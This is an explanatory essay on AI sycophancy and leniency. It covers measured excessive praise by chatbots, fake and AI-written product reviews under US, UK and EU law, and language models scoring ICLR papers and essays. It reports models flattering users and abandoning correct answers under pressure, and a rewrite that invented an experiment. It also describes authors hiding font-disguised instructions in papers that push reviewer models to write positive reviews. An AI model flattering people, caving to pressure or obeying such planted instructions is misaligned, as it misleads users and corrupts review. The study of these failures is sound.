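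Suppose α = 1, β₀ = 0 and β = 4. An experienced manager (E = 0.75) makes a weak argument (V = 0.25), and the model's praise is 0.6. The warranted praise is σ(4 × −0.5) = σ(−2), or about 0.12, so the excess is about 0.48. If a beginner (E = 0.25) makes a strong argument (V = 0.75) and gets the same reply, the warranted praise is σ(2), or about 0.88, so there is no excess. If the argument is as good as expected from its author, the warranted praise is 0.5 and the same reply has an excess of 0.1.

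These values are only for illustration. To set the real ones, two of the researchers read 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and marked where the praise was excessive. They then applied the measure to four models, using 13,200 combinations of a user, a contribution and a wording. The contributions were answers to school maths, chemistry and economics questions, pieces of moral reasoning, and profound-sounding statements with little meaning. In half the cases the user gave only the contribution, and in the other half they added "What do you think?"

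| Model | Excessive praise, all replies | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Asking "What do you think?" increased excessive praise in all four models, even though the question doesn't change the quality of the contribution. This is a problem for anyone who wants an opinion on their work, since they have to ask for it somehow. One of GPT-5.4's figures looks wrong. The overall rate should be the average of the rates for the two wordings, as it is for the other three models, but GPT-5.4's two rates average 11.2%, which doesn't match its reported overall rate. If 11.2% is the correct overall rate, GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude.

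The subject mattered much more than the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. For moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. When a user offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality". Models usually praised the result rather than the person, and the praise was most often excessive when it called something insightful or nuanced. Praise for a correct answer was usually deserved.

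When the researchers read the replies themselves, they found a smaller contrast for Claude. It praised excessively in 29.6% of its moral reasoning replies and 5.7% of its chemistry replies, a ratio of about 5 to 1 instead of 140 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the two methods give nearly the same results. By both methods, models flatter far more when there is no answer key. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test business plans or product designs, but these have no answer key either, so the moral reasoning figures are probably the better guide to how models judge them.

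The amount of praise also varied much less than the amount people deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by warranted praise. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, from 0.04 to 8.12, while the praise it actually gave rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. This is the same rating compression seen in Judge B, but in words instead of scores. The 200-fold figure is less reliable than the fourfold one, because the people who labelled the replies said only whether praise was excessive. Once the formula allows more praise than the model gave, the data barely constrain how much more. The fourfold rise means that stronger praise does carry some information.

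The models also adapted their praise little to the user's ability. On the maths, chemistry and economics questions, GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% of users at every ability level. In moral reasoning and the other open-ended tasks, the most able users got about as much praise as the least able. These results are more consistent with models praising everyone by default than with models working out what each user wants to hear. Model judges' reluctance to reject research hypotheses, even when no author is asking, also supports this explanation.

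### When encouragement is appropriate

Defenders of the models can reply that encouragement is often the right response. Vennemeyer and colleagues agree that praise can improve motivation and persistence, although they also cite research in which praise undermined both. They say that no single threshold for excessive praise is correct in every context, and that a tool for children might reasonably praise more than a tool for professionals.

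People disagree about where that point is. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, to label replies without training in the method. Measured by Cohen's kappa, the teachers' agreement was 0.581 with each other and 0.454 on average with the researchers, compared with 0.742 between the two researchers. So outsiders recognise excessive praise, but the exact rates partly reflect the researchers' taste. The measure still matched the teachers' labels fairly well. Given one reply that a teacher had called excessive and one that they hadn't, it would score the excessive one higher about 84% of the time. GPT-5.4 managed about 70% when asked to judge the replies directly, which suggests that one chatbot is not very good at detecting another's flattery.

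In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make the broader criticism that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive the models' replies, even though they argue that sycophancy is a matter of how people treat each other. The teachers' labels and the experiments with users partly answer this. But the teachers were judging praise for imaginary users, and someone who has just shared a first novel might disagree about how much praise is too much.

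The other counterargument is that between 68% and 88% of replies in the study, depending on the model, contained no excessive praise. This is good evidence against the claim that models flatter everybody all the time. It's less reassuring to someone who wants a model's opinion of a plan, because the average includes chemistry answers and replies with no praise. In moral reasoning, about half of GPT-5.4's replies contained excessive praise.

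As with the five products, the user needs to know whether good work gets this praise more often than bad work does. The model's warmth is a problem only if it leads the model to say the same thing about plans of different quality.

### Newer models

Developers have had time to respond since most of these tests. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports on research in which chatbots accepted obvious falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, after repeated pushing. According to the University of Cincinnati, where some of the researchers work, AI companies have made substantial changes since then.

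Results from autumn 2026 are mixed. Illingworth describes a November report by UNESCO and University College London, for which researchers disputed correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report gives no results for individual models, so it doesn't show whether the newest ones did better. Illingworth then made false claims about the climate in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and applied similar pressure. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist.

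Twenty-seven conversations are too few to rank the three. These tests also used questions with known answers, the kind on which Vennemeyer and colleagues found the least flattery. A model could learn to insist on established facts and still tell most people that their business plan is excellent.

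## The case that a review must come from someone who used the product

On the third view, a product review is testimony from someone who has used the product. Someone buys a kettle, boils water in it for a month, and reports what happened. Readers value the report because the writer has used the kettle and they haven't. A model has never used a kettle, so on this view its review is worthless, even if the model never flatters anyone and its star rating is exactly right.

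The argument matters less for essays and business plans, which a judge can read in full, than for things like wine, shoes and restaurant meals.

### Why a correct rating isn't enough

A review can be worthless even if its rating is right, because a review is evidence about a product only if it would probably have been different had the product been different.

Suppose one kettle design in five starts to leak after a month. Owners of a leaky design mention the leak in 30% of their reviews, and owners of a sound one never mention leaks. A buyer reads ten reviews of one kettle and finds no leaks in any of them. If ten owners wrote those reviews, the chance of finding no complaints about a leaky design is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. By Bayes' rule:

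chance that the kettle leaks = (0.2 × 0.028) / (0.2 × 0.028 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.7%

If all ten reviews are real, they cut the risk of a leak from 20% to under 1%. If the seller invented all ten, none would mention a leak whether or not there was one, so the risk is still 20%. With five real reviews and five invented ones, the risk is 4%, nearly six times what a reader who trusted all ten would calculate.

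A buyer learns nothing about a kettle from an invented five-star review, even if the kettle deserves five stars, because the seller would have posted the same words about a leaky one.

The testimony view goes too far if it means that nothing a model writes about a product can help a buyer. A model that has read owners' complaints or a table of return rates may well give the leaky kettle a lower score, so its verdict carries information. But the view is right that the model adds no new observation of the kettle. A buyer who reads ten owners' reviews and then a model's verdict based on them has still heard from only ten owners.

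People who have used a product also miss some of its problems. Farronato and Zervas compared millions of Yelp reviews with hygiene problems in New York restaurants. According to INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), the reviews gave useful information about problems that diners experience directly, such as pests and spoiled food, but little insight into less visible ones that inspectors check. Similarly, an owner can honestly give five stars to a kettle that boils water well but has dangerous wiring.

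Buying the product does not make a reviewer honest either. INFORMS's *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales* describes how sellers recruit people in private online groups, then pay them to buy a product and praise it. Because these reviewers did buy the product, a platform that checks only for a purchase would mark their reviews as verified. The view therefore needs to require that reviewers report their experience truthfully, as well as that they have used the product.

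### Three test cases

In the first case, a seller asks a model for twenty enthusiastic reviews in the voices of different customers. These fail completely as testimony because the customers don't exist. A person hired to make up the same reviews would mislead buyers just as badly, so the fault lies in inventing the reviews, not in using a model. But a model makes them cheaper to produce. According to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, cited generative AI as one reason false reviews had become prevalent.

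In the second case, a customer types "boils fast, handle gets hot, box arrived dented, 4 stars" about a kettle, and a model turns this into a paragraph. The review is still the customer's testimony as long as every claim comes from them, just as it would be if they had dictated it to a friend. But if the model adds that the kettle is quiet enough to use while the baby sleeps, that part is made up. Readers would struggle to spot it because the customer, the purchase and the rating are all real. A reasonable test is whether the customer could answer a question about each sentence.

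Customers seem to use models mainly for editing, according to a survey by Bazaarvoice, a company that collects and distributes product reviews. It found that 23% of people who write reviews use AI for them at least sometimes. Of those who use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 83% said they write the full review first and use the chatbot only for grammar and tone.

Bazaarvoice has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells an AI tool that suggests topics to reviewers. People who post invented reviews are also unlikely to admit it in a survey. 53% of respondents said they give the AI notes and bullet points to work from, which is closer to ghostwriting than to correcting grammar. Some users (35%) themselves feared that AI could introduce inaccurate product details.

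Readers are less accepting of the practice. In the same survey, 64% said that reviews written with AI are not authentic, although only 16% were very confident that they could recognise one. BestLyfe Group's *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026) reports a YouGov survey for Yelp in which 88% of review readers opposed AI-generated reviews. On the testimony view, it is a mistake to object to all AI wording, because that counts against the customer with the hot handle as well as the seller who made everything up. A filter for AI-sounding language could have the same flaw.

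The third case is a model's assessment from specifications, openly labelled as such. One example is an estimate that a 3-kilowatt kettle should boil a litre of water in about two minutes. This is a judgement rather than testimony, so the questions about leniency, compression and flattery apply to it. Its quality also depends on the information the model had. GPT-5-mini did well at rating typists from their results but badly at rating chief executives from their names.

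An assessment like this may be more useful than fifty owners' reviews for judging hidden properties. Under the testimony view, it is objectionable only when someone presents it as an owner's review. If a shop averages the model's stars with the customers' stars, for example, more people appear to have tried the kettle than actually have.

### Where US law draws the line

American law treats the three cases in nearly the same way. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. Its central section bans businesses from writing, creating or selling a consumer review that materially misrepresents any of three things:

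1. whether there is a real person behind the review;
2. whether that person has used the product or come across it in some other way;
3. what their experience of it was.

A business also breaks the rule if it buys a review that it knows, or should know, is false in one of these ways. A star rating counts as a review even without text, so a seller can't avoid the rule by having a model post five-star ratings and write nothing.

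The third item covers reviewers' testimony about their experience but not their judgement of the product. According to FTC staff guidance, the section applies to false accounts of "what actually happened" when reviewers used a product, but not to reviewers who say they like a product when they don't. Ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for anything they say in reviews.

The rule has no special requirements for AI, as the law firm Mintz (2024) points out, but it applies to AI-generated reviews like any others. The seller's reviews from invented customers therefore clearly break it. The review written up from the customer's notes doesn't, provided the account is true, because the rule doesn't depend on who chose the words. Businesses have less freedom. Under the staff guidance, they shouldn't supply the text of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for believing it is true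 to the person's experience. A shop that sends customers a glowing, ready-to-post paragraph from a model would have trouble meeting that standard.

The labelled assessment falls outside the definition of a consumer review, since no consumer claims to have written it. But a separate section bans businesses from passing off review sites they control as independent. If a kettle maker runs a site where a model ranks kettles, including the maker's own, and calls the rankings independent, disclosing who owns the site won't fix the false claim.

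The rule also covers some reviews that look honest. A business can't offer a reward for five-star reviews, even if the reviewers disclose it, though it can reward reviews whether they are positive or negative. Managers can't review their own company's products without saying who they are. The rule also bars businesses from using groundless legal threats to remove bad reviews.

The rule's largest gap is that retailers displaying customers' reviews have no duty to check whether they are fake, and aren't liable for false ones they neither wrote nor bought. Shoppers also can't sue under the rule, so its effect depends heavily on FTC enforcement.

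As part of early enforcement, the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 22 December, told companies that staff had reason to believe they were breaking the rule and gave them five business days to reply. It gave the example of a company that rewarded employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtained reviews from people who had never used its products. The letter made no formal finding, but warned that a court could impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

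### The case against Rytr

The FTC also took action against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, but later set aside its order. Among dozens of other uses, the assistant offered to write testimonials and reviews. In September 2024, before the new rule took effect, the FTC accused Rytr of breaking the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the complaint alleged that the tool often produced reviews containing specific, material details unrelated to what the user had typed. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order* adds that some subscribers had allegedly generated tens of thousands of reviews.

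Rytr settled, and the final order, issued in December 2024, banned it from offering any AI service for generating consumer reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. A year after the order, the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel it, following a White House instruction to look for past decisions that unduly burdened AI.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two main reasons. First, a company can be responsible for deception by its customers if it supplies them with deceptive material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a particular customer will use its product to deceive. The FTC now found that the complaint had shown none of these. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review from Rytr, and it had acknowledged a legitimate use, the "editable first draft of a review".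 Second, the unfairness charge requires actual or likely substantial injury to consumers, and the FTC found that the complaint had not adequately alleged that either.

Ferguson's dissent compared the tool to pencils, paper and typewriters, which people can also use for false advertising. The comparison works for a customer who types in notes and gets back the same notes in better prose. It works less well if the tool makes up details, such as that the kettle is quiet, because a pencil doesn't add claims to what its user writes. The order's answer is that users can edit the draft. That makes honest use possible, but the customer has to notice the invented sentence and delete it.

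The reversal concerns the maker of the tool. A business that posts invented reviews still breaks the 2024 rule, whichever tool it used.

### British and European rules

UK and EU law also require reviews to reflect genuine experience, and both place more duties on sites that publish them. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines a fake review as one that falsely purports to reflect a person's genuine experience. Since April 2025, it has banned traders from submitting or commissioning fake reviews. Unlike the American rule, it also requires traders who publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones out. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK regulator, can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

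In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned false consumer reviews since amendments took effect in May 2022. Traders also can't claim that reviews come from people who bought or used a product unless they take reasonable steps to check. As in the United States, sellers can't use reviews from invented customers, whether a person or a model made them up, but real customers can get help writing theirs.

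### What false reviews do to sales

The best evidence of harm comes from Amazon. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li identified about 1,500 products whose sellers had sought fake reviews through private Facebook pages, then tracked the ratings, prices, advertising and sales ranks of these products and their close competitors. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, the sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average. Honest rivals sold 4.4% fewer units and cut their prices to compete. Shoppers gained from those lower prices but lost at least as much by choosing worse products.

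These sellers paid people, so the study measures the harm from false reviews in general, not from AI-generated ones. If AI-generated reviews work equally well, a seller can now get the same benefit for much less money.

Shoppers in the study knew that fake reviews existed but were very bad at telling which products had them. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of manipulation, and reading the reviews didn't improve their guesses. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, one of the better signs that a rating is credible. Models may make this sign less reliable, since they make it easy to produce many reviews. The University of South Florida (2025) describes five experiments in which people classified reviews as real or fake, and attributes their errors to "truth bias", the tendency to believe information unless there is strong evidence against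 it.

A 2026 George Mason University study seems to support the opposite conclusion. It examined the warning banner that Yelp places for about 90 days on the pages of businesses it suspects of manipulating reviews. The study suggests that businesses using fake praise can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust, according to Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026).

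Both findings can be true, because the Amazon shoppers mostly didn't know who was cheating and the Yelp users did. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026) note in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* that Amazon removes fraudulent reviews without alerting shoppers. They also studied 4,963 businesses that received Yelp's warnings between 2012 and 2023, and found that ratings fell as soon as the warning appeared. Some of that fall may reflect the loss of fake five-star reviews, but they conclude that customers also penalised the businesses.

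For a seller thinking only about money, the choice depends on the chance of public exposure. If *G* is the gain from fraud that goes unnoticed and *L* is the loss from exposure, fraud pays on average when:

chance of exposure < G / (G + L)

If exposure costs three times as much as successful fraud earns, fraud still pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. The two studies can't supply real values for this formula, because a restaurant on Yelp and a phone charger seller on Amazon have different customers and different reputations to lose. But the formula shows why a heavy penalty for businesses that get caught may not deter the rest.

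Platforms have mixed incentives to raise that chance. In Gandhi and colleagues' model, quietly removing fakes costs a platform the most revenue in the short run. A platform would profit most by persuading the public that it polices fakes heavily while blocking only enough of them to be believed. But Watson and colleagues' study gives platforms a reason to be more open, because people who saw a warning thought the platform had more integrity, and those who reviewed a business under a warning later wrote better reviews of other businesses.

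## Whether models score work higher than people do

Peer review is a fair test for a model because a reviewer can judge a scientific paper by reading it, whereas reviewing a product like a kettle requires using it. It is also unusually well documented. Some machine-learning conferences publish their papers with the reviewers' scores, so researchers can have a model score the same papers and compare the results.

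### AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025, researchers who had submitted papers to the ICLR 2026 conference complained that some of the reviews they received seemed to come from chatbots. Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, ran one on all of the roughly 75,800 reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores on average.

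Emi concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because using AI only to reword a review wouldn't change its score. But generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and might have given high scores without it.

The 21% also depends on the detector. On a sample of about 600 ICLR papers, Pangram's tool classed 24% of reviews as fully AI-generated, while the rival detector in *Sem-Detect* (2026) classed only 5% that way and most of the rest as human reviews polished by a model. Pangram's tool seems good at recognising purely human text, since it classed none of the conference's 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found 58 cases in which authors had publicly accused a reviewer of using AI, and the tool had independently flagged 50 of those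 reviews as fully AI-generated. The detectors disagree mainly about reviews that mix human and AI writing.

ICLR already allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After the complaints, it warned that it could reject the submissions of reviewers who posted false claims or invented references. It didn't punish anyone solely because a detector had flagged their review. ICLR later said that it had run two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee decisions, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could treat this as one sign of a poor review, and ICLR said it would stop using reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor ones.

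The AI-generated scores were less informative than the human ones about whether a paper was accepted, but better than chance. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

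This comparison favours the human reviewers. Many papers had several human reviews but only one AI review, and an average of several scores is more reliable. On papers with at least two of each, the gap shrank to five percentage points (80% against 75%). Area chairs also knew which reviews the detectors had flagged, so they may have given those scores less weight.

### Do AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers?

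The most thorough study of such scores is *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* by Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026). They collected more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. At ICLR 2025, about 27% of reviews and 3% of papers were above that threshold.

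At first, AI-assisted reviewers seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. These are the average scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were more generous to both kinds of paper, but the difference was much larger for AI-assisted papers. Some research areas might both use more AI and give higher scores, so the researchers allowed for this with a regression:

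score = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + an adjustment for research area

Here *P* is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 for an AI-assisted review and 0 otherwise. An AI-assisted review changes the expected score of a human-written paper by β₂ and that of an AI-assisted paper by β₂ + β₃, so β₃ measures any extra increase for AI-assisted papers. The estimates were 0.253 for β₂ and 0.376 for β₃, almost the same as in the table, so research area explained very little.

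But the regression still compares different papers, and the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews might have been better than those that didn't. To rule this out, the researchers compared the scores within each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. Scores from AI-assisted reviews were 0.244 points higher for human-written papers and 0.340 points higher for AI-assisted ones. The extra increase for AI-assisted papers had fallen from 0.376 to 0.096 points, and a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

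The quality of the papers could explain even this remaining difference. The researchers set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, and compared the other reviews. Among papers that scored 3 or less in the set-aside review, AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. Among better papers, the gap nearly disappeared, so AI-assisted reviewers were mainly lenient towards weak papers. AI-assisted papers were also more often weak.

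A rough calculation shows how this could look like favouritism. In the within-paper comparison by quality, 52% of AI-assisted papers and 28% of human-written ones were in the lowest group. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing to any other paper. AI-assisted papers then gain 0.23 points on average and human-written papers gain 0.12. The difference of 0.11 is close to the 0.096 the researchers found, even though the imaginary reviewers ignore how a paper was written.

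This doesn't rule out favouritism. The researchers found no significant difference within each quality group, but the two middle groups contained only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers. Their regressions for middling papers still showed about 0.5 points of extra leniency. A single human review is also a crude measure of quality. Still, general leniency towards weak papers explains most of the pattern, even if AI-assisted reviewers don't recognise or prefer AI-assisted writing.

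The gap of 0.244 points isn't necessarily the effect of using AI either. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers, and lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI. Whatever the cause, the AI-assisted reviews were somewhat less useful, agreeing with the final decision 73.8% of the time, against 77.7% for human ones. When AI-assisted reviewers disagreed with the decision on a borderline paper, they had favoured a paper that the conference rejected 92% of the time.

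### GPT-4o as reviewer and as decision-maker

People who use AI to help write a review can overrule the model. To see what a model would do alone, Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

GPT-4o was much more lenient than people. It scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than they did, and AI-assisted papers 2.2 points higher. Whatever the paper's quality, nearly all its scores were between 6 and 7, which is just where a paper begins to look acceptable.

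A judge that gave every paper the same score would also show a larger gap for AI-assisted papers, so the gap again need not reflect favouritism. If that score were 6.5, it would be about 1.4 points above the average human score for human-written papers (5.12 over the two years) and about 2.4 points above the average for AI-assisted papers (4.15). GPT-4o's gaps were close to these. Among accepted papers, GPT-4o scored both kinds about 0.7 points too high.

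So people who used AI in their reviews were far less lenient than the model alone. They may have lowered its scores, asked it to be critical, or used it only to write up opinions they already had.

GPT-4o became much harsher when the researchers instead gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the final decision. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). All 44 were among those 107, so GPT-4o recognised strong papers but rejected most of those that people considered good enough.

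This result is hard to explain by a tendency to please alone. The two tasks differ, since a decision-maker sees other people's criticisms and must choose between yes and no. Sharma, Joachims and Dean suggest that GPT-4o may also have misinterpreted the scale. ICLR labels a score of 8 "accept", but reviewers know that an 8 means a very good paper and that papers with lower scores often get in. A model that takes the labels literally will give high scores to papers it recommends accepting, then judge other people's scores to be low.

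GPT-4o's leniency depended on what the researchers asked it to do. It might call a paper promising when an author asks for a score out of ten, but reject the same paper when asked to decide whether to accept it.

Area chairs don't seem to have copied models' decisions on papers. At ICLR 2025, up to 49% of the chairs' written summaries showed substantial AI involvement. Given the same reviewer scores, chairs with AI-assisted summaries were slightly more likely than other chairs to accept a paper, while GPT-4o was much less likely to.

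### Newer models

GPT-4o is now old, and some later models are much less lenient. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. The conference had chosen 100 of them for talks and 100 for posters, and had rejected the other 100. The researchers matched the groups by topic, removed any mention of the decision and turned off web search. These are the median scores:

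| | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers about the same scores as people did, but scored the papers chosen for talks lower. Gemini gave higher scores than people did to all three groups (rejected papers, posters and talks), and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably distinguished talks from posters. No model gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers gave both.

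The published test statistics appear to come from half the stated sample (100 accepted papers and 50 rejected ones). If so, people scored the accepted paper higher in 92% of random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, compared with 79% for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude and 69% for Gemini.

People have an unfair advantage in these comparisons, because the conference used their scores to choose the talks. Some papers probably got talks because they happened to get enthusiastic reviewers, and a second group of people would have been less impressed. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only 0.18. From this, we can calculate how well two independent groups of four reviewers would agree on average:

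(4 × 0.18) / (1 + 3 × 0.18) ≈ 0.47

If one group scores a paper two points above average, we would therefore expect a second group to score it only about one point above average. We would also expect the second group to give higher scores than the first group did to the papers the first group liked least. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. New human reviewers would also look "harsher on the best papers", so this pattern doesn't show that GPT-5.4 or Claude has a bias against excellence.

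The same effect could make a fair judge look lenient towards weak papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean largely avoided this problem by using one human review to sort the papers, then comparing the AI-assisted reviews with the other human reviews. Scores in both sets should move towards the average by the same amount, so this effect should not account for the leniency they found.

### When close scores tell us little

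One recent model agreed with human reviewers more closely than they agreed with each other. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared individual reviewers' scores for 504 ICLR 2026 papers with the average score from each paper's other reviewers. Human reviewers differed from this average by 16.5% of the scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.8%, GPT-5.5 by 18.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 20.9%.

Claude's result is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge can do well on this measure by keeping its scores near the middle. Suppose three people give one paper 2, 4 and 6, and give a better paper 4, 6 and 8. For both papers, their scores differ from the average of the other two people's scores by 3, 0 and 3, or 2 on average. A judge that gives both papers a 5 is off by only 1 on average, so it does better than the human reviewers even though it scores the two papers the same.

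Claude noticed some differences in quality, giving an accepted paper a higher score than a rejected one about 71% of the time. This is the better evidence of its ability as a judge, and it shows moderate rather than superhuman skill.

Conversely, a model can give scores that are far too high but still rank papers well. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected 50 ICLR 2026 papers in the versions reviewers originally saw. Authors often fix problems after review, so a model that reads the corrected paper has less to criticise. Human scores averaged 4.3, compared with 6.8 for GPT-5 and 7.9 for each of the open models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3.

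GPT-5's scores still correlated at 0.62 with each paper's average human score. If single reviewers correlate with each other at 0.18, even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.68 against an average of four reviewers, so GPT-5 may have ranked the papers nearly as well as the human scores can measure. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from 50 papers, but most of GPT-5's error seems to be leniency, which a user could partly correct by subtracting 2.5 points.

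This correction wouldn't help with the other two models. Llama gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03. Qwen's averages were 7.95 and 7.86. Neither model's scores correlated significantly with the human ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports similar results for two other open models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL. Human scores rose from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances, but both models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 when the models read only the text. When Qwen2.5-VL also saw the figures, its scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points for every group of papers.

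The models' written reviews were sometimes as enthusiastic as their scores. Fichtl and colleagues found strong endorsements, such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution", in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

Llama's reviews were also about four times as long as people's, so they had more chances to include such phrases. If people wrote reviews of that length and used the phrases at their usual rate per word, about 66% of their reviews would contain one, still well below Llama's 94%. GPT-5 used them in 16 of its 50 reviews. Its reviews were more than seven times as long as people's, so it used the phrases less often per word than people did, even though its scores were 2.5 points higher.

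### Useful criticism with an unreliable score

A model can find a paper's faults and still give it too high a score. GPT-5's reviews mentioned 46% of the problems that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential in human reviews, but only 12% of the minor ones. GPT-5 raised more of the human reviewers' criticisms than a single human reviewer did, mostly because it wrote more. After allowing for the number of criticisms, it did about as well as a human reviewer.

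Authors and reviewers seem to find such comments helpful. The AI conference AAAI provided an AI-generated review of every main-track paper in 2026, alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that this cost less than $1 per paper and that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Baumann and colleagues add that respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate small issues and to make technical errors.

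An author can prefer a review's comments without trusting its score. If the review says an experiment is missing, the author can check that, but can't check a score of 7 in the same way. The list of faults is therefore likely to be more useful than the overall rating to someone who wants an opinion on a draft.

### Raising the score without improving the paper

If a score measures quality, it shouldn't rise much when only the wording changes. Baumann and colleagues tested this by having models rewrite 60 papers in response to an AI review, without running new experiments. They used two rewriting models, three reviewing models and four sets of instructions. The rewrites raised scores by 0.45 points on average, and each one cost about $0.25.

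Some of that increase might be deserved if the rewrites were clearer, and no independent human reviewers compared the two versions. But the researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, and found that most of the changes were to style. The changes that looked more substantial were often worthless or false. One rewrite included an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures. GPT reviewers tended to reward the rewrites more than Claude did, which could reflect self-preference, since GPT models had done the rewriting.

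Authors can also cheat by submitting a file with a hidden instruction to write only a positive review. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a special font, so that people saw ordinary text while models read the instruction. Among papers that had originally scored below 8, the hidden instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's score in 76% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 9.5%. A high score from a vulnerable model may therefore reflect the author's instruction rather than the model's own assessment. ICLR now treats such instructions as misconduct.

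### Essays and search results

Student essays show a similar pattern to research papers. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, using seven marking criteria and four sets of instructions. ChatGPT's average marks were higher than the human ones in all but one case, and one of its marks differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100. It gave weak essays higher marks than people did and strong essays lower ones, and its marks were closest to the human ones for essays of average quality.

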